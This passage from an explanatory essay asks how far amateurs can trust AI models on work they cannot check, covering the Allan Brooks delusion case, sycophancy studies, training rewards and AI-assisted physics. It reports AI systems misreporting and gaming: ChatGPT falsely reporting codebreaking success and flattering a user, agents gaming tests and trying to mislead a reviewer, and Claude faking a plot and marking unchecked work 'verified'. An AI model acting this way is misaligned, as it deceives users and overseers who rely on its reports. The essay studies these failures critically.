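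In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter outside Toronto who had not finished high school, watched a video about pi with his son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours, he and the chatbot developed "chronoarithmics", a supposed theory in which numbers change over time. He came to believe it could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. He later gave the whole conversation to the New York Times, whose analysis appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

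Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him. He also wanted proof, and codebreaking offered a quick and clear test. ChatGPT wrote real programs for it, but when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks couldn't understand the code well enough to notice, so his only account of the result came from the model that had helped him with the theory.

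Brooks's friends were excited, but *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that his older brother told him to snap out of it. When Brooks told ChatGPT, it replied with a long explanation of why his brother thought so and why Brooks was not deluded. At ChatGPT's urging, he wrote to security agencies and cryptographers. DT Next reports that only a mathematician at a US federal agency answered, and asked for proof. In Milton's account, the one person who answered sent Brooks some puzzles to crack with his theory and later stopped replying. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious.

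Silence from experts is very weak evidence that a claim is false. If experts ignore 99 percent of the false claims that strangers send them and 95 percent of the true ones, each unanswered letter multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. It then takes ten unanswered letters to cancel one agreeing reply that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Brooks had written to dozens of people, including many junior researchers he felt sure would be curious, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that their silence was the first thing to weaken his certainty.

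Brooks finally got a sound assessment from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, though not at the first attempt. When he first described his theory, Gemini replied that if it were viable, he would be an almost unprecedented genius. That would be true of anyone with a viable theory that could do such things, so it was no evidence that his was viable. On 24 May he opened a new conversation and asked neutrally how likely it was that somebody who had made such a discovery with ChatGPT's help was wrong. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks took its objections to ChatGPT, which defended the theory, and he passed messages between the two for half an hour until ChatGPT conceded that the results were not real.

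Gemini could reject the story on 24 May because Brooks gave it the whole story in one message, without weeks of agreement before it. When Times reporters instead gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of his conversation with ChatGPT and asked each for the next reply, both went along with the discovery, as ChatGPT had. Brooks stopped believing in the discovery because he started a new conversation and asked a question that didn't reveal the answer he hoped for.

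Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's own tools on one stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 percent of them and flattered him as unique in 91 percent. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had designed a deceptive and sycophantic product. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and said it was working to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress.

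Sycophancy may not have been the only cause. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and noted that Brooks had been using cannabis and barely sleeping. Brooks disputes that cannabis played a part, and his therapist does not think he was psychotic. Chandra and colleagues note that by early 2026 a support group had documented almost 300 cases of people whose conversations with chatbots had led them into delusions. A count of known cases can't show how common they are. Most amateurs who are wrong about a theory, like the surveyor, will never be in Brooks's state.

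### Current models still lean towards the user

Brooks used a version of ChatGPT that is long out of date, and newer models are supposed to disagree more. The broadest measurement of AI sycophancy is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger, with the user leaning in opposite directions in the two messages. They sent all 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, some as recent as Claude Fable 5.1, and had another AI model count the arguments in each reply for and against the user's leaning.

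Each of the 102 models gave, on average, more arguments for the user's side than against it. The earliest models leaned slightly less toward the user than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The researchers tested three models at both low and high reasoning settings, and each leaned about as much at either setting. In live conversations, a chatbot that was slightly more sycophantic than the average model gave about five arguments for the user's side for every three against.

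These messages were short, and longer exchanges are probably worse. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports tests of three models on exam questions they had shown they knew by answering correctly both before and after the answer options were reordered. The researchers then gave the models a wrong opinion. All three abandoned the right answer more often when the opinion was repeated over several rounds than when it was stated once.

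All this is compatible with real progress on extreme cases. Milton reports that OpenAI designed GPT-5, the August 2025 successor to the version Brooks used, to be noticeably less sycophantic, and that some users mourned the old one. 404 Media describes an April 2026 study in which researchers posed as a user with delusions and found some of the five chatbots they tested much safer than others. A model can avoid telling a man that he has broken the world's encryption and still give an ordinary user five arguments for what they prefer and three against it. The surveyor will meet this milder slant, because his idea resembles ones that physicists have published and doesn't sound deluded.

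A model that disagrees more often doesn't necessarily give the amateur better evidence. Suppose a model endorses 98 percent of true theories and 95 percent of false ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a theory is true by only 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. A model that endorses only 10 percent of each seems more rigorous, but its approval doesn't change the odds at all. If a model endorses 90 percent of true theories and 30 percent of false ones, its approval triples the odds and its disapproval cuts them to a seventh. Training a model to resist users can even make it worse at distinguishing true theories from false ones, since it also has to give way when the user has a good argument. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating (2026)* warns of that danger in its title. The amateur can't easily find out which kind of model he has, because he would need to test it on theories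 he already knew to be true or false.

### Users who have other evidence

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users learn about the world only through the chatbot, while real people also have books, friends and experience. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model of the same spiral, shows that genuine outside information can dislodge a belief that a sycophantic assistant has entrenched. The salon owner's double booking was this kind of information.

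But the simulated conversation requires only that outside evidence be rare or weak compared with the replies, not absent. Brooks had a brother, friends, several dozen experts and a second chatbot, but he exchanged more than 5,000 messages with ChatGPT. He also ran much of the outside evidence through ChatGPT before deciding what to make of it. The surveyor would do the same if he pasted a physicist's objection into his usual conversation and asked what was wrong with it.

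The strongest evidence against the pessimistic view comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who also tested how slanted advice affects people's decisions. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each worked through ten of the 30 tasks, which included estimating a tax bill and investing a small sum. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, though they should have ended up further apart if sycophancy had been the stronger influence. On tasks with a correct answer, it also made their errors smaller. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected the gap to widen.

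Sycophancy still had an effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, about 77 percent of its arguments supported the user's side, up from 62 percent, and the gap between the two camps no longer narrowed significantly. The balance of arguments best predicted how far people moved, and flattery predicted it least. This fits the number game, where praise did less harm than the choice of examples. The researchers suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it, which is supported by the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less.

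Selection hurt people in the number game because the default chatbot tended to leave out the triples that would have corrected them. In the decision tasks, three in eight arguments went against the user, and the chatbot often had something useful to add. People became more confident after talking to it, and on the tasks with correct answers, the increase was partly justified. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that the results may differ for beliefs closer to people's identity, and a theory someone has worked on for a year is surely such a belief.

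The surveyor's situation resembles the tax task in that the model has learned the relevant facts from experts. Cosmologists know what follows from w = 0, so even a slanted conversation might bring it up. But the model has little basis for judging whether a new theory of quantum gravity is right, except general physics and what the user has told it. The more he has told it, the more its replies will sound like independent confirmation of his own ideas.

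## Why AI models are more reliable where answers can be checked

The surveyor can expect a current model to calculate w correctly, but he has much less reason to trust its opinion on whether his theory is worth another year of work. Part of the reason is that developers can train models on millions of calculations that a computer can mark, but they have no answer key for new theories of dark energy.

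### Rewarding code that passes its tests

A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic test of the answer instead of a person's approval. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether two salon bookings overlap. The developer has some tests ready. Ten to twelve overlaps with eleven to twelve, for example, but ten to eleven does not. The model writes eight versions of the function. Two pass every test and earn a reward of 1. The other six earn 0, including one that compares only the starting times, as the salon owner's first app did. In a common form of this training, the program scores each version by subtracting the average reward of the group:

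A = r − r̄

Here r is the version's reward and r̄ is the average, 0.25. The two working versions score 0.75 and the others −0.25. The program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, making the model more likely to write what it wrote in the working versions and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems near the limit of its ability. For a math problem, the program can compare the model's final number with the known answer.

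When a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, a confident explanation doesn't increase the reward, because the tests check only the result. This also means that a derivation gets the full reward if it reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out.

### Rewarding what a reviewer approves of

The developer has no such test for a business plan or a theory of quantum gravity, so it has to reward approval. The approval may come from people, a program that predicts what people prefer, or another AI model with a list of criteria.

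Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard derivation. Ten are right, 60 contain mistakes that the reviewer notices, and 30 are wrong but convincing. The reviewer approves 40. If training eliminates the kind of attempt the reviewer rejects and keeps the other two in the same proportion, the next 100 attempts will contain 25 right answers and 75 convincing wrong ones. The model is now right 25 percent of the time instead of 10, but the reviewer's approval rate has risen from 40 to 100 percent. Someone with the reviewer's level of knowledge no longer sees the mistakes that used to appear in most of the answers, which were a warning that the problem was too hard for the model.

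Training for human approval can also make a model's wrong answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to questions, or for programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and evaluators often marked them "unsure". So an amateur who judges answers by their explanations may prefer the model that is wrong more often.

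Those models are long out of date, and later work, including Yang and colleagues', suggests that approval training is not the only source of sycophancy. The incentive to please a reviewer remains, though the reviewer may now be a machine. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives his impression, not a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly".

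When there is no test for an answer, the developer can't use one to train the model, and the amateur can't use one to catch the model's mistakes. A model therefore tends to be least reliable at judging work when its user most needs help judging it. Sometimes, however, only the amateur lacks a test. Physics has thousands of exercises with known answers, so a developer can train a model on calculations that the surveyor could never check. He benefits from tests that other people wrote, as long as his question resembles theirs.

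### Ten measurable failures and 92 research proposals

Two studies from August 2026 show the contrast within AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the measurable task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and hiding uncertainty. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five public tests. For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring methods also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

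For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For that reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents may have won largely because they could see their scores.

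The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), had no such score. It tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5, then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and rated one proposal at least two points higher. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60 percent of the time, and the other 18 models were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

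Even 60 percent is not far from chance. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would give a score at least that high about one time in 25, so with 19 models in the test, one might well do so by luck. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it was allowed more reasoning, and by a similar amount when it rated proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability. But when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

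The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. The surveyor chooses his own question, so this bias could lead a model to rate his theory highly for answering it well, even if a physicist would have told him to ask a different one.

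Models can show good research judgement when they can test their ideas by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. The best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37).

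These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because checks can both train a model beforehand and correct it while it works. The agents that reduced deception and the models that designed experiments got results back as they worked, whereas the models that compared proposals had only the text. Some of the gap would probably remain if they had all been trained identically. This is somewhat encouraging for amateurs, who can't retrain a model but can sometimes give it a test to run.

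### When the experts disagree

The low scores on research proposals may also reflect an unreliable answer key. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly about. Requiring a gap of two points raised agreement further but left fewer pairs to test on.

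Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to see why researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Talking can fix such mistakes. But in 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An experiment could settle whether a technique works, but nobody had carried out the proposals, and experiments cannot settle how much novelty should count.

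A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each of two experts picks it with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For agreement of 77 percent, q, the accuracy of each expert, must be about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the first expert's choices only 87 percent of the time, because it would be marked wrong whenever the expert was wrong. Fable 5's 60 percent match would mean that it picked the better proposal about 64 percent of the time. By the same formula, the experts' initial agreement of 53 percent implies an accuracy of about 62 percent, so experts who agree barely more often than chance may still judge proposals better than chance.

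However, the independence assumption is doubtful. If the ten researchers shared a mistaken belief about what works, they could agree because of it, and a model trained to match them would learn the mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-run safety research could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident that a dangerous system is safe.

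Models' research ideas can be checked against later events instead of opinions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write research proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But publication shows what researchers chose to work on, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against the model that proposed it.

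### Agents that ignored their own laboratory results

A model that can run experiments can still fail to use the results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) tested agents on laboratory tasks such as identifying the chemicals in a solution. The agents could run tests, many of them simulated, and read what they found. In 68 percent of the runs analysed, they ignored evidence they had gathered. In 53 percent, they made a claim without designing a test for it. They revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26 percent of runs.

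Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the 68 percent figure comes from 619 annotated tasks and counts any task in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, so a long and otherwise careful run could be included. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the study, also labelled the steps. It was the newest of the three and dates from September 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models ignore evidence.

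Agents ignored evidence more often in routine procedures such as molecular simulation (82 percent of runs) than in tasks where they had to form and test hypotheses (60 percent), which is also not what a simple contrast between checkable and uncheckable work would predict. Ignoring evidence did less harm in routine work, because an agent could succeed by following the right steps without learning much along the way. On the broadest versions of two chemical identification tasks, even the best agents scored below 60 percent.

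All these tasks had known answers, so a developer could use them to train a model with verifiable rewards. But Ríos-García and colleagues argue that judging agents by their results cannot detect bad reasoning, and that training has to target the reasoning itself. An agent that guesses the right chemical from habit would earn the same reward as one that tested for it. The guess fails when the solution is unusual, and an amateur with a new theory is by definition asking about an unusual case.

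A more recent study, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), helps to explain the lapses. It tested whether agents overlook data because they already think they know the answer. When the study altered gene data to support the opposite conclusion, agents followed the altered data in 58 percent of runs. When it replaced the gene names with meaningless labels, they followed the data in 93 percent. The agents could analyse the evidence, but familiar names led them to rely on memory instead. This can help the surveyor, because a model that falls back on textbook cosmology will often be right where he is wrong. It would be a drawback if he had real data that contradicted the textbook.

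*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (November 2026) found that agents could repair a faulty system without identifying what was wrong with it, even though they had usually run an experiment that would have revealed the cause. When the researchers explained what to expect under each possible cause, the agents picked out the decisive observation, but they could not work out what to expect themselves. A repair is easy to check because the system either works again or doesn't. An amateur who sees it working may also believe the agent's explanation of the cause, even though no one has tested it.

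### Passing the test without doing the task

Verifiable rewards also have a weakness, because the model learns to pass the test. If the developer tests the booking function on only three pairs of appointments, a model can earn the full reward with code that recognises those three pairs and returns the expected answers. The function would then fail on other pairs. Training would make this trick more common, just as it does code that works, because both earn the same reward.

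Chen and colleagues looked for cheating of this kind in all 1,601 of their agents' attempts and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that copied the format of the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and it did so through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

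The low rate reflects how much work went into the evaluation. The agents never saw the questions, a separate program did the scoring, and another program read their code before it could run. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every one of the three to five tests to score above zero. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

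An amateur usually has none of these protections. The salon owner might write down five bookings that the app must handle and tell an agent to keep working until all five work. This is sensible, and a current model will usually respond by fixing the code. But she can't read the code to see whether the agent fixed it or just added special handling for those five bookings. She would learn more by trying a sixth booking that she hasn't mentioned to the agent than by repeating the five.

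### Skill that carries over

Some of the skill that models learn from checkable tasks carries over to other work. Otherwise, the surveyor would have little use for them. GPT-6 Astra did well on the physicists' unpublished problems, whose answers it could not have seen in training. Breaking a problem into steps, noticing a contradiction and trying another route are useful whether or not anyone can check the result. Fable 5 did better on the research proposals when it reasoned more, which may be a modest example of this.

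The evidence that AI models are reliable is weaker for tasks that require judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of a widely used index of AI capabilities, yet it scored below chance at choosing between proposals. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both leaders of the index and four other models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help either, as Conlon and Schwardmann found for sycophancy.

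Such training might still teach models judgement. The test of research proposals is small, its answer key is disputable, and models that can run experiments already outperform experts on some research problems. But a user can't assume that a model's judgement has improved as much as its ability to calculate. The surveyor may watch a model solve equations that would take a physicist a day, then trust it just as much when it calls his theory promising.

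## Speculative physics: checks that need an expert

An experiment would test the surveyor's ideas better than his model can, but new theories of fundamental physics rarely get tested this way. They have to agree with existing physics wherever anyone has measured, so they differ from it mainly where measurement is hard. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider fall far short of the Planck energy, so in the simplest estimates quantum gravity would change them by only about one part in 10³⁰. The most precise measurements in particle physics reach about one part in 10¹³. Many theories also contain an adjustable number, such as the mass of a new particle. If a search finds nothing, theorists can raise the mass until the particle is out of the machine's reach.

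Physicists therefore do much of their early testing on paper. They check that the units match and that the theory agrees with a trusted older one under ordinary conditions. They also check that it respects symmetries (an experiment should give the same result whichever way the laboratory faces) and fits published data. Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, adds that momentum must be conserved and that the probabilities of all possible outcomes of a collision must add up to 1. A theory that clearly fails any of these tests needs more work, but many false theories pass them all.

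### Three attempts at a law of gravity

Suppose the surveyor turns from dark energy to galaxies. Stars far from the centre of a galaxy orbit faster than the gravity of its visible matter would allow, and their speed hardly falls with distance. Most physicists put this down to dark matter, an unseen substance. The surveyor suspects that gravity has a second part, which weakens more slowly. Newton's law gives the pull of a mass M at distance r as GM/r², where G is the constant of gravity, and he writes

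g = GM/r² + GM/r

A star on a circular orbit at speed v needs a pull of v²/r. Far out, where the second term dominates, this gives v² = GM, so the speed no longer depends on distance, as he had hoped.

The units are wrong, however. GM/r² is an acceleration, in metres per second squared, while GM/r is in square metres per second squared, so adding them is like adding a length to an area. A law of nature can't depend on the choice of units, but this sum does. At the Earth's distance from the sun, the second term is 150 billion times as large as the first if he measures in metres, and negligible if he uses light-years.

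He could find this in a minute, and a model would repair it by dividing the second term by a fixed length L:

g = GM/r² + GM/(rL)

Far from the centre, v² is now GM/L, and an L of about 17,000 light-years gives roughly the right speed for the outer Milky Way. But L has to be the same everywhere. If one galaxy has a hundredth of the visible mass of another, the formula predicts that its outer stars orbit at a tenth of the speed, whereas astronomers find about a third.

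That too has a repair, which is to let L grow with the square root of the mass:

g = GM/r² + √(GMa)/r

Here a is a constant acceleration of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. The formula gives v⁴ = GMa, which fits galaxies of very different sizes. In the surveyor's theory of dark energy, he guaranteed the match by setting k to 0.7. The match to galaxies could have failed, because a single value of a has to fit all of them, so he has good reason to be excited.

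The law also has to work close to a star. At Mercury's distance from the sun, the second term adds about one part in 18,000 to the sun's pull. An extra pull of this form makes the orbit's closest point to the sun shift backwards by about π/18,000 radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the point would shift backwards by about four degrees in that time. Astronomers see it move forwards by 0.16 degrees a century, and the other planets and general relativity account for nearly all of that.

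The formula also violates conservation of momentum. Suppose two stars are alone in space, and one is four times as heavy as the other. The second term pulls each star with a force proportional to its own mass times the square root of the other's mass, which gives 4 × √1 = 4 for the heavy star and 1 × √4 = 2 for the light one. These forces don't cancel, so the pair would accelerate for ever with no outside force acting on it.

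Physicists have partly rescued the idea. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed a law that behaves the same way far from a galaxy's centre but whose extra effect fades where gravity is strong. The next year he and Jacob Bekenstein revised it so that it conserved momentum, though most cosmologists still prefer dark matter.

None of these tests takes more than an afternoon, and a current model could run them all. But nothing in a formula about galaxies suggests testing it against Mercury. A physicist thinks of Mercury because every earlier change to the law of gravity had to pass that test. The surveyor could ask the model which tests a new law of gravity must pass and tell it to run them, but he would then have to know whether it had actually run them.

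### Schwartz reads the draft

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz found in the last two weeks of December 2025 that such assurances can be unreliable. In *Vibe Physics*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, he describes leading the company's Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation at the level of a second-year graduate student. He gave it only text prompts, never edited a file himself, and chose a problem he was confident he could solve alone.

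The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris from a collision between an electron and a positron. At one value of the C-parameter, the usual approximations give nonsensical results, and Schwartz's project aimed to correct the prediction there. He first asked all the leading models to produce the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had three models draw up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. The project took more than 110 drafts, 36 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and over 40 hours of computing on his own machine.

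After three days, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations and plots. The draft looked professional, and the plots showed what he expected. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. He spent a couple of days having Claude correct these problems, until it reported no more mistakes no matter how he asked.

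Claude had also drawn a plot of the prediction with an uncertainty band that looked excellent. Schwartz had told it to combine three standard sources of uncertainty, but it decided one was too large, left it out, and then altered the curve to make it smoother. The correct version, which Schwartz eventually published, looks similar to the faked one, so someone comparing them by eye would have had no reason to prefer either.

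The worst error was at the start, in a formula that splits the calculation into parts. All the later results depended on this formula, and Claude had taken part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to be sure it was wrong. His correction was two sentences long, and Claude then derived the missing piece, recalculated what depended on it and got the formula right.

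Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to run. One was renormalization group invariance, which means that the answer must not depend on an energy scale the physicist chooses for convenience. Another was the fixed-order limit, in which the new formula must reproduce simpler results that physicists already trust. Each check exposed mistakes. Schwartz estimates that a student who had never done such a check might have needed two weeks, while Claude took about five minutes.

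But when Claude worked without close supervision, it marked things as "verified" that it had not checked. When asked to show that its formulas agreed with the simpler results, it produced documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper. In its code, it once used a simplified formula for a limiting-case test, which passed automatically because one factor became 1. An amateur could ask for the right test by name and receive a page headed "verification" even though Claude had not done a real test.

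Asking Claude to check again helped only up to a point. It tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz had to keep asking until it found no more. But if he pressed it hard on a single point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify it. He could tell whether Claude had corrected an error or just agreed with him because he could follow the physics. He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work, which caught many mistakes, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

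Schwartz considers the finished paper a valuable contribution, with a new theorem of a kind that physicists rarely find. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. His expertise let him catch the errors and make use of a fast but unreliable assistant. An amateur following the same procedure would probably have stopped at the faked plot, when the model found no more errors.

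Claude Opus 4.5 is a year old, and newer models make fewer calculation errors of this kind. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, describes a different problem, which arose in October. He and Claude had built a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

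### The ninth loop

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons, published a list of problems that an AI would have to solve to impress him. He wanted something computationally hard that he knew from his own experience (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). The problems came from his old field, the study of scattering amplitudes, which are the formulas physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to bounce off each other in a given way.

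Physicists calculate an amplitude as a series of corrections called loops. Each loop makes the answer more precise and multiplies the work, so most calculations stop at two or three. For one amplitude with six particles, Lance Dixon of Stanford University and his collaborators went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. One of von Hippel's problems was to extend this calculation to nine loops.

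Two Anthropic physicists had the answer by the end of the month. 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* ("In just a few days, the large model Claude completes a nine-loop scattering amplitude calculation"), reports that they described the problem to Claude Fable 5.1 in one sentence and then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Claude did the calculation by two independent methods, each costing one to two thousand dollars, and the results agreed on all 100,000-plus non-zero coefficients. Dixon then verified the result himself.

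Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and others had developed. 4 gravitons describes it as starting with a plausible answer and narrowing it down until he can be confident that it is right. As a much simpler example, suppose a physicist knows that the answer has the form a + bx + cx². If a symmetry requires the same value at x and −x, b must be 0. If the answer has to be 1 when x is 0, a is 1, and if a simpler calculation gives 3 at x = 1, c is 2. The formula is now 1 + 2x², with nothing left to adjust. If another known limit requires 9 at x = 2, the formula passes a test it could have failed.

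This result comes mainly from symmetries and known limits, which physicists elsewhere use to reject theories. No particle accelerator can test it, because its underlying theory is a simplified model that physicists use to try out methods. The result is still among the best-checked an AI has produced in physics.

In 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel stresses that the problem had "a clear recipe", which physicists had refined over several papers. Another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI. He also says Anthropic "happened to pick a challenge that was particularly easy to verify". Anthropic paid him for his guest post, but he kept control of what he wrote. He has not seen the model's logs, but he expects that other physicists would soon notice any exaggeration because the company used a publicly available model.

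An amateur with a few thousand dollars could have typed the same sentence. Specialists had already chosen the problem, published the method and shown what a correct answer must satisfy, and one of them was willing to check it. For quantum gravity, von Hippel sees no such method. He calls it "a question of which bullets you're willing to bite", since every approach gives up something physicists want to keep, and skill at calculation doesn't settle which sacrifice is right.

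A result from February 2026 had a less complete recipe. Physicists had found that an amplitude for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, could be nonzero, though many had assumed it was always zero. They had worked out messy formulas for small numbers of gluons and suspected that a simple formula covered any number. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed that formula, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). The physicists then spent a week working through the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that the formula also passed two standard tests: a recursion relation, which builds the amplitude for many particles from those for fewer, and a theorem about what happens when a particle's energy falls towards zero.

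So some AI-assisted work in physics can be checked and some can't. The nine-loop amplitude is more abstract than the surveyor's law of gravity and far harder to calculate, but a wrong answer for the amplitude was much more likely to be caught.

### Theories from strangers

After von Hippel's guest post appeared, he began hearing from readers who believed they had achieved something even more impressive with AI. Some said that journals or physics preprint moderators would not accept their work. He explains on 4gravitons that he can't help because he no longer follows the research closely enough to verify a result, even in his old field. As a journalist, he would also need an independent expert to speak well of the result before an editor would publish the story.

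His main complaint is that many senders seem to want to produce a physics paper without reading any, so they don't know which tests a theory of that kind has to pass or whether somebody proposed it decades ago. An app can be useful even if it differs only slightly from a thousand others, but a theory that someone has already published is not a new contribution to physics.

He had described the habit a year earlier, in 4 gravitons' *Microdosing Vibe Physics*. The title refers to people who do theoretical physics by chatting with a model, much as vibe coders write software. They supply the hunches and leave the checking to the AI, which he thinks is backwards. A physicist's hunches are worth something because years of work on one type of problem have shaped them and the physicist discards most ideas after a few words. An amateur's hunches haven't been shaped or filtered in this way. He also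 wrote that AI was "awful at checking things", but the test of 50 research problems showed that this is out of date for calculations.

One amateur who replied under the post, n8girard, had spent six months developing a hypothesis with ChatGPT and Grok 3. The commenter knew the risks well, writing that the models call every idea brilliant before they evaluate it and that the praise is addictive. n8girard recommended having one model review another's work, writing simulations and proofreading everything, but had found no substitute for discussion with people and asked whether any physicist would act as a mentor. n8girard seemed much more cautious than Allan Brooks, who believed that he could break the world's encryption. But someone who knows about flattery and takes sensible precautions may still have no one who can say which test the hypothesis would fail.

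### A physicist's paper and a composer's

Someone with training may still miss the error. In late 2025 the journal *Physics Letters B* published a paper by Stephen Hsu, who announced that its main idea came from GPT-5. Hsu is an experienced theorist who in 2004 raised the objection about w that defeats the surveyor's theory of dark energy.

His new paper was about whether physicists can make quantum mechanics nonlinear without contradicting relativity. The standard equations are linear, meaning that when a system is in a combination of two states, each part develops as if the other were absent. In a nonlinear version, the parts would influence each other. The paper derived a condition that nonlinear theories would have to satisfy to be compatible with relativity.

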